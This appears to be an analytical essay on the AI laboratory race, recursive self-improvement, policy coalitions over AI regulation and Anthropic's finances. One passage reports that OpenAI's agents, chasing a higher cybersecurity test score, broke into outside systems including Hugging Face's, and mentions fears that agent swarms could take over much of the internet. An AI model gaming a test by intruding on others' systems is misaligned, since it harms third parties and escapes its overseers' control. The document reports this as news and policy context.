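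Critics of the laboratories think this is roughly what happened, and Musk now partly agrees. In July 2026 he told the editor of *The Economist* that he had backed OpenAI to balance Google, but that its founding and Anthropic's later split from it had ended up accelerating the race. The pressure began before OpenAI had done any research. On the day of its launch, Altman told Musk that DeepMind was about to make huge counteroffers to his new staff, and proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google treated it as an emergency and merged its two main AI laboratories within months.

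The founders usually reply that powerful AI was coming anyway. This is reasonable, since Google's researchers invented the transformer, and Google had the chips, staff and money to train large models without encouragement from OpenAI. But OpenAI may have made powerful AI arrive sooner, though we can't know for certain. If it brought the race forward by even two years, that left two years less for alignment research. Karnofsky later accepted on a podcast that faster progress was bad in itself because it left less time to prepare, but said that OpenAI had also set some important precedents.

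OpenAI's charter of April 2018 offered a more specific safeguard, a promise to stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. This would end a race between two laboratories that trusted each other, but OpenAI decides for itself which rivals count as safety-conscious.

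The laboratories' history suggests that such trust is rare. OpenAI's founders worried about DeepMind, even though DeepMind's founders were themselves worried about safety. Anthropic's founders then left OpenAI, Musk started xAI in 2023, and Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 to start Safe Superintelligence. Each new group accepted the argument that careful people should build powerful AI first but didn't believe that the existing laboratories were careful enough, and the same reasoning could justify founding new laboratories indefinitely.

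Anthropic's founders also reply that research on making the most capable models safe requires access to those models, and that a leading company can persuade others to copy its safety practices. This argument would still hold if takeoff were slow. Tallinn acknowledged a drawback in 2023, when he said that it was great to have a company focused on safety but that funding one more laboratory was also proliferation.

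### Deep learning, rich companies and scarce researchers

Much of this would have happened without any belief in self-improvement. In 2012 Sutskever, Alex Krizhevsky and Geoffrey Hinton entered a neural network in a contest for recognising objects in photographs, and it beat the other entries by a wide margin. Large companies then had a commercial reason to want the technology, since it could improve search, translation and advertising. Google bought the three men's tiny company a few months later.

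A rich company didn't need to expect an intelligence explosion to spend heavily on neural networks. Google started Google Brain in 2011, before the contest, and Facebook opened its AI laboratory in 2013 under Yann LeCun, who has never expected a sudden takeoff. Both laboratories grew enormous. In 2017 Sutskever estimated that Google Brain had about 100,000 graphics processors, compared with OpenAI's 600.

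Technology companies also supplied the money that let the other laboratories grow.

| Laboratory | Early money from people who feared or hoped for superintelligence | Later money from a technology company |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | About $2.25 million from Thiel's firm (2010) | Google bought it for a reported £400 million (2014) |
| OpenAI | About $40 million from Musk (from 2015) and $30 million from Open Philanthropy (2017) | $1 billion from Microsoft (2019) |
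| Anthropic | $124 million in a round led by Tallinn (2021) and $580 million in one led by Bankman-Fried (2022) | Up to $4 billion from Amazon (2023) |

Microsoft's motives are unusually well documented. In 2016 it offered OpenAI $60 million worth of computing for $10 million, on terms that included OpenAI promoting its cloud service. Musk said the offer made him feel nauseous, and Microsoft dropped the condition. Before Microsoft's much larger investment in 2019, its chief technology officer told Satya Nadella and Bill Gates that he was "very, very worried" about how far the company had fallen behind Google in AI, a concern that didn't depend on believing in superintelligence.

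The early money mattered more than its size suggests, because Microsoft and Amazon could only invest in laboratories that already existed. In 2010 very few investors would fund research towards AGI, so the belief may well have been decisive in getting DeepMind started. It is less certain that Anthropic needed it to survive. By 2021 language models had impressed ordinary investors too, and Anthropic's founders, given their record, could probably have raised the money elsewhere, though perhaps on terms that gave them less freedom.

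The belief also helped with hiring. Brockman reported in February 2016 that Facebook had verbally offered one of OpenAI's founding researchers about $1.25 million a year, more than MIRI's entire annual budget. OpenAI had first offered its founding staff $175,000 each. Its founders knowingly used the cause to make up part of the difference. Musk wrote that the whole point of the launch announcement was to attract talent, and Brockman later called the moral high ground "our biggest tool". Sutskever had defended open publication partly "for recruitment purposes". None of this shows that the founders were insincere, but a company will keep repeating a sincere belief that also makes hiring cheaper.

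The belief seems to have been decisive for Tallinn's investments and probably for the decision to start OpenAI, whose founders repeatedly expressed the fear in their letters that somebody else would be first. It had much less to do with OpenAI becoming a company or with the billions that followed. By then the laboratories had to pay for compute, and technology companies wanted a share in a promising product. The companies still mentioned a mission when they announced those deals, but the deals would have made commercial sense without it.

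### The same idea in 2026

The start-up Discovery Loop is closer to the Singularity Institute's original plan than any of the large laboratories were when they began. *Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop raises a $1.2B seed to automate research* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Jeff Dean, until then Google's chief scientist, founded it in August 2026 with Sanjay Ghemawat, Quoc Le and Oriol Vinyals. The company wants to automate research in machine learning, as well as in science and engineering, so its business plan depends on the belief that AI can speed up AI research. *Jeff Dean’s Discovery Loop Raises $1.2 Billion Seed Round* (2026) notes that the company has given few details of what it intends to sell.

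In *Our Seed Round*, Dean (2026) announced $1.2 billion for a team of 43 people, or about $28 million each. The total is roughly nine times what OpenAI raised in all its years as a nonprofit. Khosla Ventures, which also invested in OpenAI's first round as a company in 2019, led the round with Radical Ventures, and Alphabet also invested.

Dean writes that the company's agents have run more than 5,000 "automated improvement loops" and that it is "starting to close the loop". He doesn't say how large the improvements were, so we can tell little from the count about whether each round makes the next one easier. He also says that his team is at least ten times as productive per person as others it has seen. A small group of exceptional engineers with plenty of compute and no committees might get some of that advantage without self-improvement.

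Dean's announcement also doesn't make the argument, repeated in OpenAI's early letters, that careful people must get there before careless ones. He promises to bring the benefits of science to the world much faster. His investors include both Hinton and LeCun, who disagree about the dangers of AI, which shows that people can support the plan without agreeing on those dangers. The two may simply have wanted to back Dean, whom both have known for years.

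Laboratories now also compete for people to work specifically on self-improvement. Lilian Weng left OpenAI and co-founded Thinking Machines Lab with Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. On 28 July 2026 she announced that she was stepping down because stress and illness had become more than her health could sustain. A day later OpenAI confirmed that she was returning to work on recursive self-improvement (Constantin, 2026, *Lilian Weng leaves Thinking Machines, rejoins OpenAI in days*). Her move shows that OpenAI now treats self-improvement as a job for a senior researcher, whereas in 2016 Sutskever discussed a hard takeoff in a single paragraph of an email. It reveals less about Weng's own views, since she gave her health as the reason for leaving her company.

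## How the belief shaped alliances over AI policy

People who expect AI to automate its own research may disagree about whether the government should fund that work or imprison people for doing it. Since 2023, people on both sides have still signed the same statements and backed the same bills, because they wanted politicians to take powerful AI seriously. Their agreement usually weakened once somebody had to specify what the laboratories must do.

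### The extinction statement of May 2023

In a March 2023 letter, the Future of Life Institute asked AI laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Musk signed the letter the same month he incorporated xAI, but the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not. Amodei still thinks a pause made little sense then, and writes in his September 2026 essay that slowing down to study the alignment of those early models would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria.

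Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed this one. So did Hinton, the climate campaigner Bill McKibben, and several people who had signed the pause letter, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The statement gave no timeline, proposed no policy and did not mention self-improvement, so people who wanted to close the laboratories could agree with it, as could those who ran them.

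Over the next few months, President Biden ordered developers to report their largest training runs, and 28 countries signed a declaration on AI risk at a summit in Britain. The statement probably helped prompt these actions, though ChatGPT had already made many politicians anxious. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

### California's SB 1047

In 2024 the signatories had to take sides over a proposed binding law, California state senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047. The bill covered models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. The state could have sued a company whose carelessness led to mass deaths or at least $500 million of damage.

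Hinton and Bengio supported the bill, as did the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and more than a hundred current and former employees of AI companies. Musk supported it too, though he said it was a tough call. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen's venture firm opposed it. OpenAI argued that Congress should make such rules, and that a state law could drive engineers out of California. Anthropic first asked for large changes, including the removal of penalties that could apply before any harm had occurred. After Wiener accepted some of them, Amodei wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, though he wasn't certain.

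Two companies whose heads had signed the same statement on the risk of extinction from AI took different positions on SB 1047, the first major American bill to address that risk. Politicians also split in odd ways. Ro Khanna, who now plans a temporary ban on models that recursively self-improve, opposed the bill as a threat to small businesses and innovation.

Both houses passed the bill by wide margins, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that it regulated models by size and cost, although a small model used in a hospital or power grid might be more dangerous. That objection makes sense if you think the harm comes from how people use AI, but someone who fears a takeover that starts inside a laboratory would reply that regulators should focus on the largest models, whoever uses them. A year later Newsom signed Wiener's narrower SB 53, which mainly requires large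 developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

### Chip export controls

Limits on selling advanced AI chips to China have attracted the most durable alliance, perhaps because its members can support them for years without discovering that they have opposite goals. The Biden administration imposed the first broad limits in October 2022.

People who want the United States to win a race for superintelligence, such as Aschenbrenner and others who hold the dominance doctrine, support the chip controls because fewer chips should keep China behind. People who want to slow AI down support the controls because they reduce the number of places where an intelligence explosion could start. A longer American lead also gives American laboratories room to be careful without being overtaken, and a system that tracks where chips are could later help verify a treaty.

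Amodei argues that the United States should seek cooperation with China on safety while keeping its export controls, and that it has room to take precautions because it is ahead. Mowshowitz also supports export controls, and he backs three bills on matching allies' controls, congressional oversight of chip sales, and chip security. Sanders and Casar would use export controls for a different purpose, to stop anyone anywhere from building superintelligence.

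How well the controls work depends on how much research relies on compute, which is unsettled. A country with few chips can't have a fast loop if experiments are the bottleneck, but China may already own enough chips for one if better software can make up for scarce hardware.

The alliance would face its hardest choice if China offered a deal. A catastrophist might gladly give up the export controls for a treaty that both sides could verify, but someone who wants to beat China would see no reason to give up the advantage. So far both groups have opposed Nvidia, which wants to sell the chips, and they have lost some of the arguments. In December 2025 Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to China in return for a quarter of the revenue, a decision Amodei compared to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

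### The 2025 superintelligence statement and Tegmark's division

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published another short text, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that people can build it safely and strong public support for doing so. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, signed it alongside Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. The broadcaster Glenn Beck, Prince Harry, Hinton and Bengio also signed.

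These people shared only the belief that superintelligence is possible and that the companies are trying to build it. They didn't need to accept the whole argument about self-improvement. Bannon distrusts Silicon Valley's billionaires and Rice worries about national security, and either concern is enough reason to oppose a technology that a few companies might control.

Max Tegmark, a physicist who heads the institute, offered the text to the heads of all the American frontier labs, and none of them signed. He took this as evidence of a division within the AI safety community between people who would race to superintelligence safely and people who would not race to it at all. The first group considers superintelligence inevitable, usually because of capitalism, weak regulation or China, and so wants its own company or country to build it first. The second group expects superintelligence to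 be uncontrollable or to give a few people permanent power. Both groups had signed the 2023 sentence, which is why outsiders often took them for one movement.

In Tegmark's experience, people who would race ahead with AI prefer voluntary commitments, while people who oppose racing want binding standards like those for medicines, with nothing released until independent experts approve it. His description fits 2025 better than 2026. Amodei clearly intends to build very powerful AI, yet he now proposes mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed outsiders, and wants governments to be able to block a company's internal training runs. Opinion among ordinary effective altruists also looks more like a range than two groups. In an informal poll of 39 of them, 39% wanted AGI never built or AI paused at once, another 21% wanted a pause if AI crossed some threshold, and 31% preferred other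 regulation. The sample is tiny and, as a critic of one respondent pointed out, excludes the large donors whose views matter most.

Tegmark also chose not to define superintelligence carefully in the statement. He thought experts and legislators could settle the wording once enough people wanted a ban. This made the statement easy to sign but left the hardest part, defining the term, to whoever drafted a bill.

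### Two sides with money

Campaign spending followed the same disagreement. In August 2025 Andreessen's venture firm, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and several other investors launched Leading the Future, a political committee with more than $100 million in commitments. It favours a single, light national policy and opposes candidates who support strict state laws. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman running for Congress, who had sponsored the RAISE Act, a state safety law for frontier AI laboratories. An advertisement against him attacked his former employer Palantir's work for immigration enforcement, although a Palantir co-founder was among the committee's backers.

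On the other side, two former members of Congress, the Republican Chris Stewart and the Democrat Brad Carson, set up a network called Public First to support candidates who want AI safety rules. Anthropic gave it $20 million in February 2026.

Members of each coalition disagree about self-improvement. Brockman was already worried about an AGI dictatorship in 2017, whereas Andreessen thinks of AI as a tool. They can fund the same committee because Brockman wants to build powerful AI without fifty sets of rules and Andreessen thinks most of the rules are pointless. In his 2023 *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen wrote that any slowdown would cause deaths. In the other coalition, Anthropic's allies include people who wish that Anthropic would stop.

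### Coxon and the employees' statement

In July 2026, employees of rival laboratories signed another joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked for ways to pace automated AI development. Its 1,386 signatories included Amodei, Shane Legg of Google DeepMind, Ilya Sutskever, and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines.

Jasjeet Sekhon also signed the statement, adding a personal comment that people could "capture the benefits of the coming intelligence explosion while managing its risks" if they built the means of slowing it before they needed them. A month later he told the conference in Berkeley that self-improvement was a key part of the case for investing. Leo Gao, a signatory who works at OpenAI, compared the same explosion to "a runaway nuclear chain reaction" and wrote that laboratories had to slow down together to survive. Both could sign because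 the statement called for a way to slow down but left open whether anyone should use it.

The statement came soon after OpenAI's agents, trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, broke into outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the incident made OpenAI temporarily pause its training. Altman said afterwards that companies might have to pace AI development to give society time to prepare.

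Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, didn't think this was enough. In September he resigned and left the industry. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". As Stanciuc (2026) explains in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon thought the companies' safety work was too weak for the pressure on it, though he didn't call it fake. He also thought that his colleagues saw the danger but carried on because a rival would otherwise go faster, and that private companies should not decide such a matter alone.

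The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct. He stayed at the company even though he put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10% and said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one.

Hubinger and Coxon disagree about very little that anyone could measure. Someone in Hubinger's position can think that his work lowers the danger and that Anthropic would hire a less worried person if he left. Coxon answers that everyone at every laboratory can say this, so nobody stops. It is hard to know whether one researcher's departure slows a company, and the effect is probably small, but a public resignation also changes what outsiders believe. Hubinger's reply may have changed their beliefs as much, since critics could no longer dismiss Coxon as a disgruntled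 former employee.

### Amodei's essays and the two-to-three-day delay

A few days later Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He gave two reasons for changing his mind about slowing down. AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. The break-in at Hugging Face had persuaded him that a more capable swarm of agents could do catastrophic damage, and he feared that such a swarm might be able to take over much of the internet within six to twelve months.

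He proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Companies in democracies would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the speed of development. Finally, their governments would seek an agreement with China. The second step needs help from governments, partly because competitors who agree to slow down may break the law.

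Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman and Musk both welcomed the essay. The three men now agreed after years of accusing one another of recklessness, but none of them had committed to a particular delay. At the end of September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page text calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators, and Trump described it as "morally binding". Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies had accepted responsibility. Both readings were possible because the companies remained free to police themselves.

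In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) called for a law providing for risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI self-improvement and a general power to control the pace of frontier AI development. He still rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and that people would lose its benefits. He also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment.

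*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling the delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

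Both descriptions can be right. Anthropic's researchers keep working with existing models during the six weeks, so the January run can use better methods than a November run would have, which makes up for most of the lost time. Six weeks is still expensive for a company that may have to sell an older model against a rival's newer one. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on the announcement, adds that Anthropic is moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, which could matter more than the date of one training run.

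Other people who share Amodei's forecast were unimpressed by his proposal to slow down. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, try very hard to negotiate a slowdown with China, and resume only if the talks failed, at the slowest speed that kept the United States ahead. The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared the race to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He wants to stop the car, and he had described Amodei as proposing to slow to 50. When he learned of Anthropic's 14-day wait, Häggström (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that he should have said 85 instead of 50.

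Amodei, Lifland and Häggström all expect the loop to run fast. They disagree about how many years alignment needs and whether China would accept any agreement, and neither question depends much on the returns to research.

### From a speed limit to a ban

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced their bill in September 2026, between Amodei's two essays. It would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department wrote rules. Companies that broke the ban could lose their right to exist, and individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years. Both sponsors are on the American left, but they don't seem to oppose technology in general. Casar told reporters he was excited about medical breakthroughs, according to Roll Call.

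The definitions that Tegmark had left for later became a problem in the bill. It also bans any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", and the first of the six it lists is the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the sponsors' own press release describes today's models as able to automate such research. By that description, the bill would outlaw models that companies already use. The bill uses the term recursive self-improvement once and never defines it.

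Reason, a libertarian magazine, also objects that the bill punishes companies for what a system could do rather than for harm it has done. The strength of this objection depends heavily on whether AI advances as quickly as both camps assume. If progress is slow, a government can wait for a small disaster and then regulate, as it did with medicines and aircraft, but regulating after harm occurs may be too late if a laboratory could go from a worrying model to an uncontrollable one within months.

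In November, a day after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, Casar posted "Ban RSI". He later described a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement (RSI) alone, which he thought might win Republican votes. He could be right. A Republican already co-sponsors the proposal for a federal centre to monitor automated research. In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026), the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the technology-friendly right, expected each frontier laboratory's effective workforce to grow to hundreds of thousands within a couple of years, nearly all of it AI. It complained that this would happen almost entirely out of public view. But Trump opposes what he calls a "globalist scheme to control" AI. Even the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group that wants a deal between Trump and Xi Jinping, praised the wider bill's sponsors without endorsing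 their ban.

Amodei might even accept a narrow enough ban. He calls self-improvement a spectrum and thinks it would be dangerous for any company to go to the far end, where models build their successors without human involvement or understanding. No laboratory has reached that point. Amodei would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before a new model helps with research, while Casar would forbid some of that help altogether, but they could agree on a ban at the far end.

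### Allies who doubt the premise

Someone who doesn't expect fast self-improvement has little reason to accept the drawbacks of rules against it, so sceptics often side with the AI companies. LeCun, Andrew Ng and Fei-Fei Li, three prominent AI researchers, all opposed SB 1047. They feared that developers would stop publishing models for others to modify if the law held them responsible for what others did with those models.

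The Internet Governance Project, a group of policy researchers at Georgia Tech, reasons in a similar way. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed that the world should have the option of a coordinated pause. In its reply, *anthropic tries to revive the ai pause* (2026), the group drew on its own research to dispute the premise that self-improving software would lead to an autonomous, all-powerful system.

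Other sceptics think the same companies have already caused harm. Gebru wants rules about biased systems, surveillance and the exploitation of data labellers, none of which depends on what AI might do in 2028. People who share her view tend to work with unions and civil-rights groups. In California, for example, unions sponsored a bill in 2025 to stop employers from relying only on software to discipline or fire people. Newsom vetoed that bill too. People who see AI as a normal technology can side with either group of sceptics, depending on whether they worry more about bad rules or bad uses.

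These groups can still ally with catastrophists against a common threat. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. Unions, child-safety campaigners, civil-rights groups, AI safety groups and many Republican state officials objected. Amodei opposed the plan in *The New York Times*. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. A union that wanted to protect warehouse workers and a group that feared extinction did not need to agree about self-improvement, since both wanted states to remain free to regulate AI.

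### Whether warnings of catastrophe serve the incumbents

Sacks has accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture agenda", meaning it frightens politicians into passing rules that hold back its rivals. Anthropic denies this. Andreessen suspects other company heads of the same thing, and in 2023 he illustrated it with an old story about Prohibition. Baptists wanted to ban alcohol because they thought it was wicked, and bootleggers wanted the ban so they could sell alcohol illegally at a high price. In his version, sincere campaigners about AI risk are the Baptists and the company heads are the bootleggers.

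Regulatory capture could work in this industry. A safety law that cost every developer $10 million a year would hardly affect Anthropic, which spends billions on compute, but it might force a start-up with $50 million to give up.

But the lobbying record does not fit the accusation well. If the large companies had been using fear to get rules passed, they should have welcomed SB 1047, whose $100 million threshold exempted nearly every start-up.

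| Company | What its leaders said | What it did about binding rules |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Altman signed the extinction statement and asked the Senate for a licensing agency (2023) | Sought lighter rules in Europe (2022), opposed SB 1047 (2024), asked Washington to relieve it of state laws (2025) |
| Google | Hassabis signed the extinction statement | Opposed SB 1047 |
| Meta | LeCun dismissed the risk of extinction | Opposed SB 1047 |
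| Anthropic | Amodei signed the extinction statement and later called for a slowdown | Weakened SB 1047 before cautiously favouring it, supported SB 53, fought the ban on state laws |

OpenAI and Google opposed rules that would have bound them most. Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, who had left OpenAI over safety, complained in 2024 that Altman kept calling for regulation but opposed it when there was an actual bill. By May 2025 Altman was telling senators that it would be "disastrous" to make companies get approval before releasing a model, though the licensing agency he had proposed would have required something very similar. OpenAI seems to have been less interested in regulatory capture than in looking responsible while avoiding outside control.

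Anthropic is harder to judge because it has asked for rules more often. Some of its positions would clearly cost it money and are the opposite of what a company seeking protection would ask for. Amodei says that obeying a federal safety law should not protect companies from lawsuits, and that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas.

But Anthropic has also given its critics reason to doubt it. In February 2026 it dropped its promise never to train a model unless it could guarantee adequate safety measures in advance (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*). Four months later, while preparing to sell its shares, it asked for a pause that would apply only if several leading laboratories in several countries stopped too. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he didn't consider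 this a genuine call to slow down and thought Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead" (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*). Anthropic can answer that stopping alone would hand the lead to a less careful company, which is consistent with both sincere fear and a desire to stay in business.

A slowdown for everyone could also benefit the leading company by preserving its lead. Amodei argued in September that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". When he announced the delay and the 14-day wait, Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading, according to a Reuters report cited by Parekh. Investors evidently didn't expect the restraint to cost them much. They may have thought the measures were too small to matter, or that a law based on them would burden competitors at least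 as heavily.

Karpf, who studies political communication at George Washington University, thinks Amodei is the wrong person to set the pace even if his fear is genuine, because he runs a company that is winning the race and has told investors about a market worth $30 trillion. Amodei's own proposals for a law would let a government agency lengthen the waiting period or block a training run, but the White House accord, which he also signed, leaves those decisions to the companies.

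## What follows for each camp if self-improvement is slow

People who call self-improvement "slow" may be predicting quite different futures. An investor could lose everything in one that hardly reassures a catastrophist.

In a steady speed-up, AI makes research faster and the effect then stays about the same size. In the spring, Todd started from an estimate that AI made Anthropic's researchers 1.6 times as productive, and reckoned that progress would be only about 1.2 times as fast, because research also needs compute. METR's later estimate, about twice the old pace, is well above that. But even a lasting doubling would not be an explosion, because a laboratory would make ten years' worth of progress in five years, and the next ten years' worth would take another five.

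If adoption is slow, capability grows explosively inside the laboratories, but the economy takes many years to use it. Companies have to change how they work, and Axios also mentions governments that lack expertise and workers who have to decide when to trust the systems. Amodei expects a mild version of this delay. In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he guessed that a "country of geniuses in a data center" was one to three years away, and that trillions of dollars in revenue might follow a year or two later, or at a stretch five. AI Futures Project's *AI as profoundly abnormal technology* disputes the longer delays that Narayanan and Kapoor expect, and denies that AI progress has strict speed limits.

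Progress could also level off, because ideas become too hard to find or nobody can pay for more compute. Amodei told Patel that compute was tripling every year and that no economy could grow that fast, so the growth in compute has to slow eventually. He expects AI geniuses to arrive before then, but in this scenario progress levels off first.

A steady speed-up in 2027 might turn into an intelligence explosion by 2030. Todd thought that even the existing trend, with no acceleration, would probably lead to one within three to four years.

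### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic's finances show how much an investor depends on timing. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that by early November 2026 the company had committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on compute and infrastructure. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, or $68 billion a year at that rate. Starting from that annual figure, the table shows how long Anthropic's cumulative revenue would take to match the commitments.

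| Yearly revenue growth | Time to match $895 billion | Total revenue by the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 13 years | $289 billion |
| 20% | about 7 years | $400 billion |
| 100% | about 4 years | $1.3 trillion |

Anthropic's revenue also has to cover staff, marketing and anything else outside its compute commitments. Those commitments will be hardest to meet in the next four years. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), a later amendment raised the total slightly, with $451.6 billion of it due before the end of 2030. Flat revenue would fall about $160 billion short of that. Growth of roughly 28% a year would just cover it, with nothing left for salaries. The rest, spread over 2031 to 2045, averages about $30 billion a year, which is less than half of even flat revenue.

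Anthropic may also end up paying less or more than the total. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026), about $213.8 billion of it is for deals that Anthropic can end or that start only if certain conditions are met. Other deals, which have no fixed price and aren't included in the total, could cost another $150 billion to $175 billion. Some contracts require Anthropic to pay even for capacity it doesn't use.

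At the end of September, Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. Its share offering in November raised about $91.6 billion before fees, and it sold another $26.0 billion of shares privately to seven companies, including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and AMD (Anthropic, 2026). With that money, Anthropic could meet its commitments to the end of 2030 even if its revenue stayed flat, and have about $100 billion left for everything else. Some of the private buyers also sell chips or computing to Anthropic, so if it failed they could lose a customer as well as their investment.

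Anthropic's customers have committed to spend far less than Anthropic has. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many can cut back or leave at short notice. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) puts the revenue under contract in June at about $10.8 billion, just over 1% of Anthropic's commitments. Anthropic tells investors that it must increase revenue rapidly to pay its bills, and that it expects its growth rate to fall.

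So far, growth has been closest to the bottom row of the table. The research firm Sacra reports that annualised revenue rose from $65 billion in July to $80 billion in October. At that pace, revenue would more than double in a year, which is far below the tenfold yearly growth Amodei described to Patel.

Anthropic could honour every contract and its shareholders could still lose much of their money. In June PitchBook calculated that a $965 billion valuation required revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030, with gross margins of 40% to 50%. The November offering valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, according to AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). At 28% annual growth, revenue in 2030 would be only about $150 billion.

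A steady speed-up in AI progress might suit Anthropic's suppliers better than its shareholders. Models would keep improving and customers would probably keep buying, but rivals would stay only months behind. A start-up like Recursive, whose whole purpose is to build AI that improves itself, would have much less to offer.

Slow adoption poses a different danger, because the company could go bankrupt even if it is right about the technology. Data centres take a year or two to build, so a laboratory has to order them before it knows how much it will sell. Amodei gave Patel the example of buying $1 trillion a year of compute for the end of 2027, on the assumption that revenue would keep growing tenfold. If revenue then came to $800 billion, "no hedge on earth" could save him. He said this was why Anthropic could not buy as much compute as his forecast seemed to justify.

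Patel found this hard to reconcile with the forecast. He argued that if drug companies and banks wouldn't hire the geniuses, the geniuses could start their own companies, or the laboratory could set them to work on AI. Amodei replied that drugs would still need trials, and that a company that overbought might go bankrupt before the investment paid off. His caution makes sense, but it shows that the head of a leading laboratory won't risk the company on the date he thinks most likely. EconoTimes reports that he plans around a low-growth scenario, near the tenth percentile of what he expects.

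### Railways, telecoms and the products that already exist

Investors have lost fortunes on technologies that worked. In the 1840s the British invested heavily in railways, and by 1850 railway shares had lost well over half their peak value, but passengers and coal merchants could still use the lines. In the late 1990s telecoms companies laid far more optical fibre than anyone could use. Global Crossing, which had built a worldwide network, went bankrupt in January 2002, and the much larger WorldCom followed in July. Internet companies later used the cables to carry video cheaply.

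A similar crash in AI would leave less behind. Rails and fibre last for decades, but an AI chip may be out of date in a few years. The buildings and power connections would last longer, and users would keep the methods and any published models. Global Crossing and the other fibre companies built well ahead of demand, whereas Anthropic has been so short of compute that it paid high prices for short-term rentals.

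Investors' best reply is that present products may be enough. Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used in the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra. Kahn reports that the company makes more than two dollars of revenue for each dollar it spends on computing infrastructure. That ratio presumably excludes much of the research compute, because that alone came to about 60% of revenue in the first half of the year.

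If progress levelled off, some of this research spending could stop. Amodei described a hypothetical laboratory that pays $100 billion a year for compute. Half of the compute serves customers and supports $150 billion of revenue, and the other half trains new models, so the laboratory makes a profit of $50 billion. Without the training, the profit would be $100 billion.

But Amodei also pointed out that a laboratory that stops training falls behind and loses its customers. If every laboratory stopped improving at once, none would fall behind the others, but open-weight models would probably catch up within months. Amodei expects the few leading companies to keep prices above costs, as economic models of such markets predict. That is harder when customers can run an equally good model themselves. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts already cut Anthropic's revenue growth between the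 second and third quarters by about $600 million. So present products could support a profitable company, though perhaps not one with $900 billion of commitments.

### Which fears survive

A steady speed-up weakens the catastrophists' premises that depend most on speed. Researchers would have time to study a fault in one model before a much more capable one arrived. A laboratory six months behind would still be a serious competitor, so one system would be less likely to gain a lead that nobody could undo. The premise about unintended goals still holds, since an AI built slowly can also learn the wrong goals.

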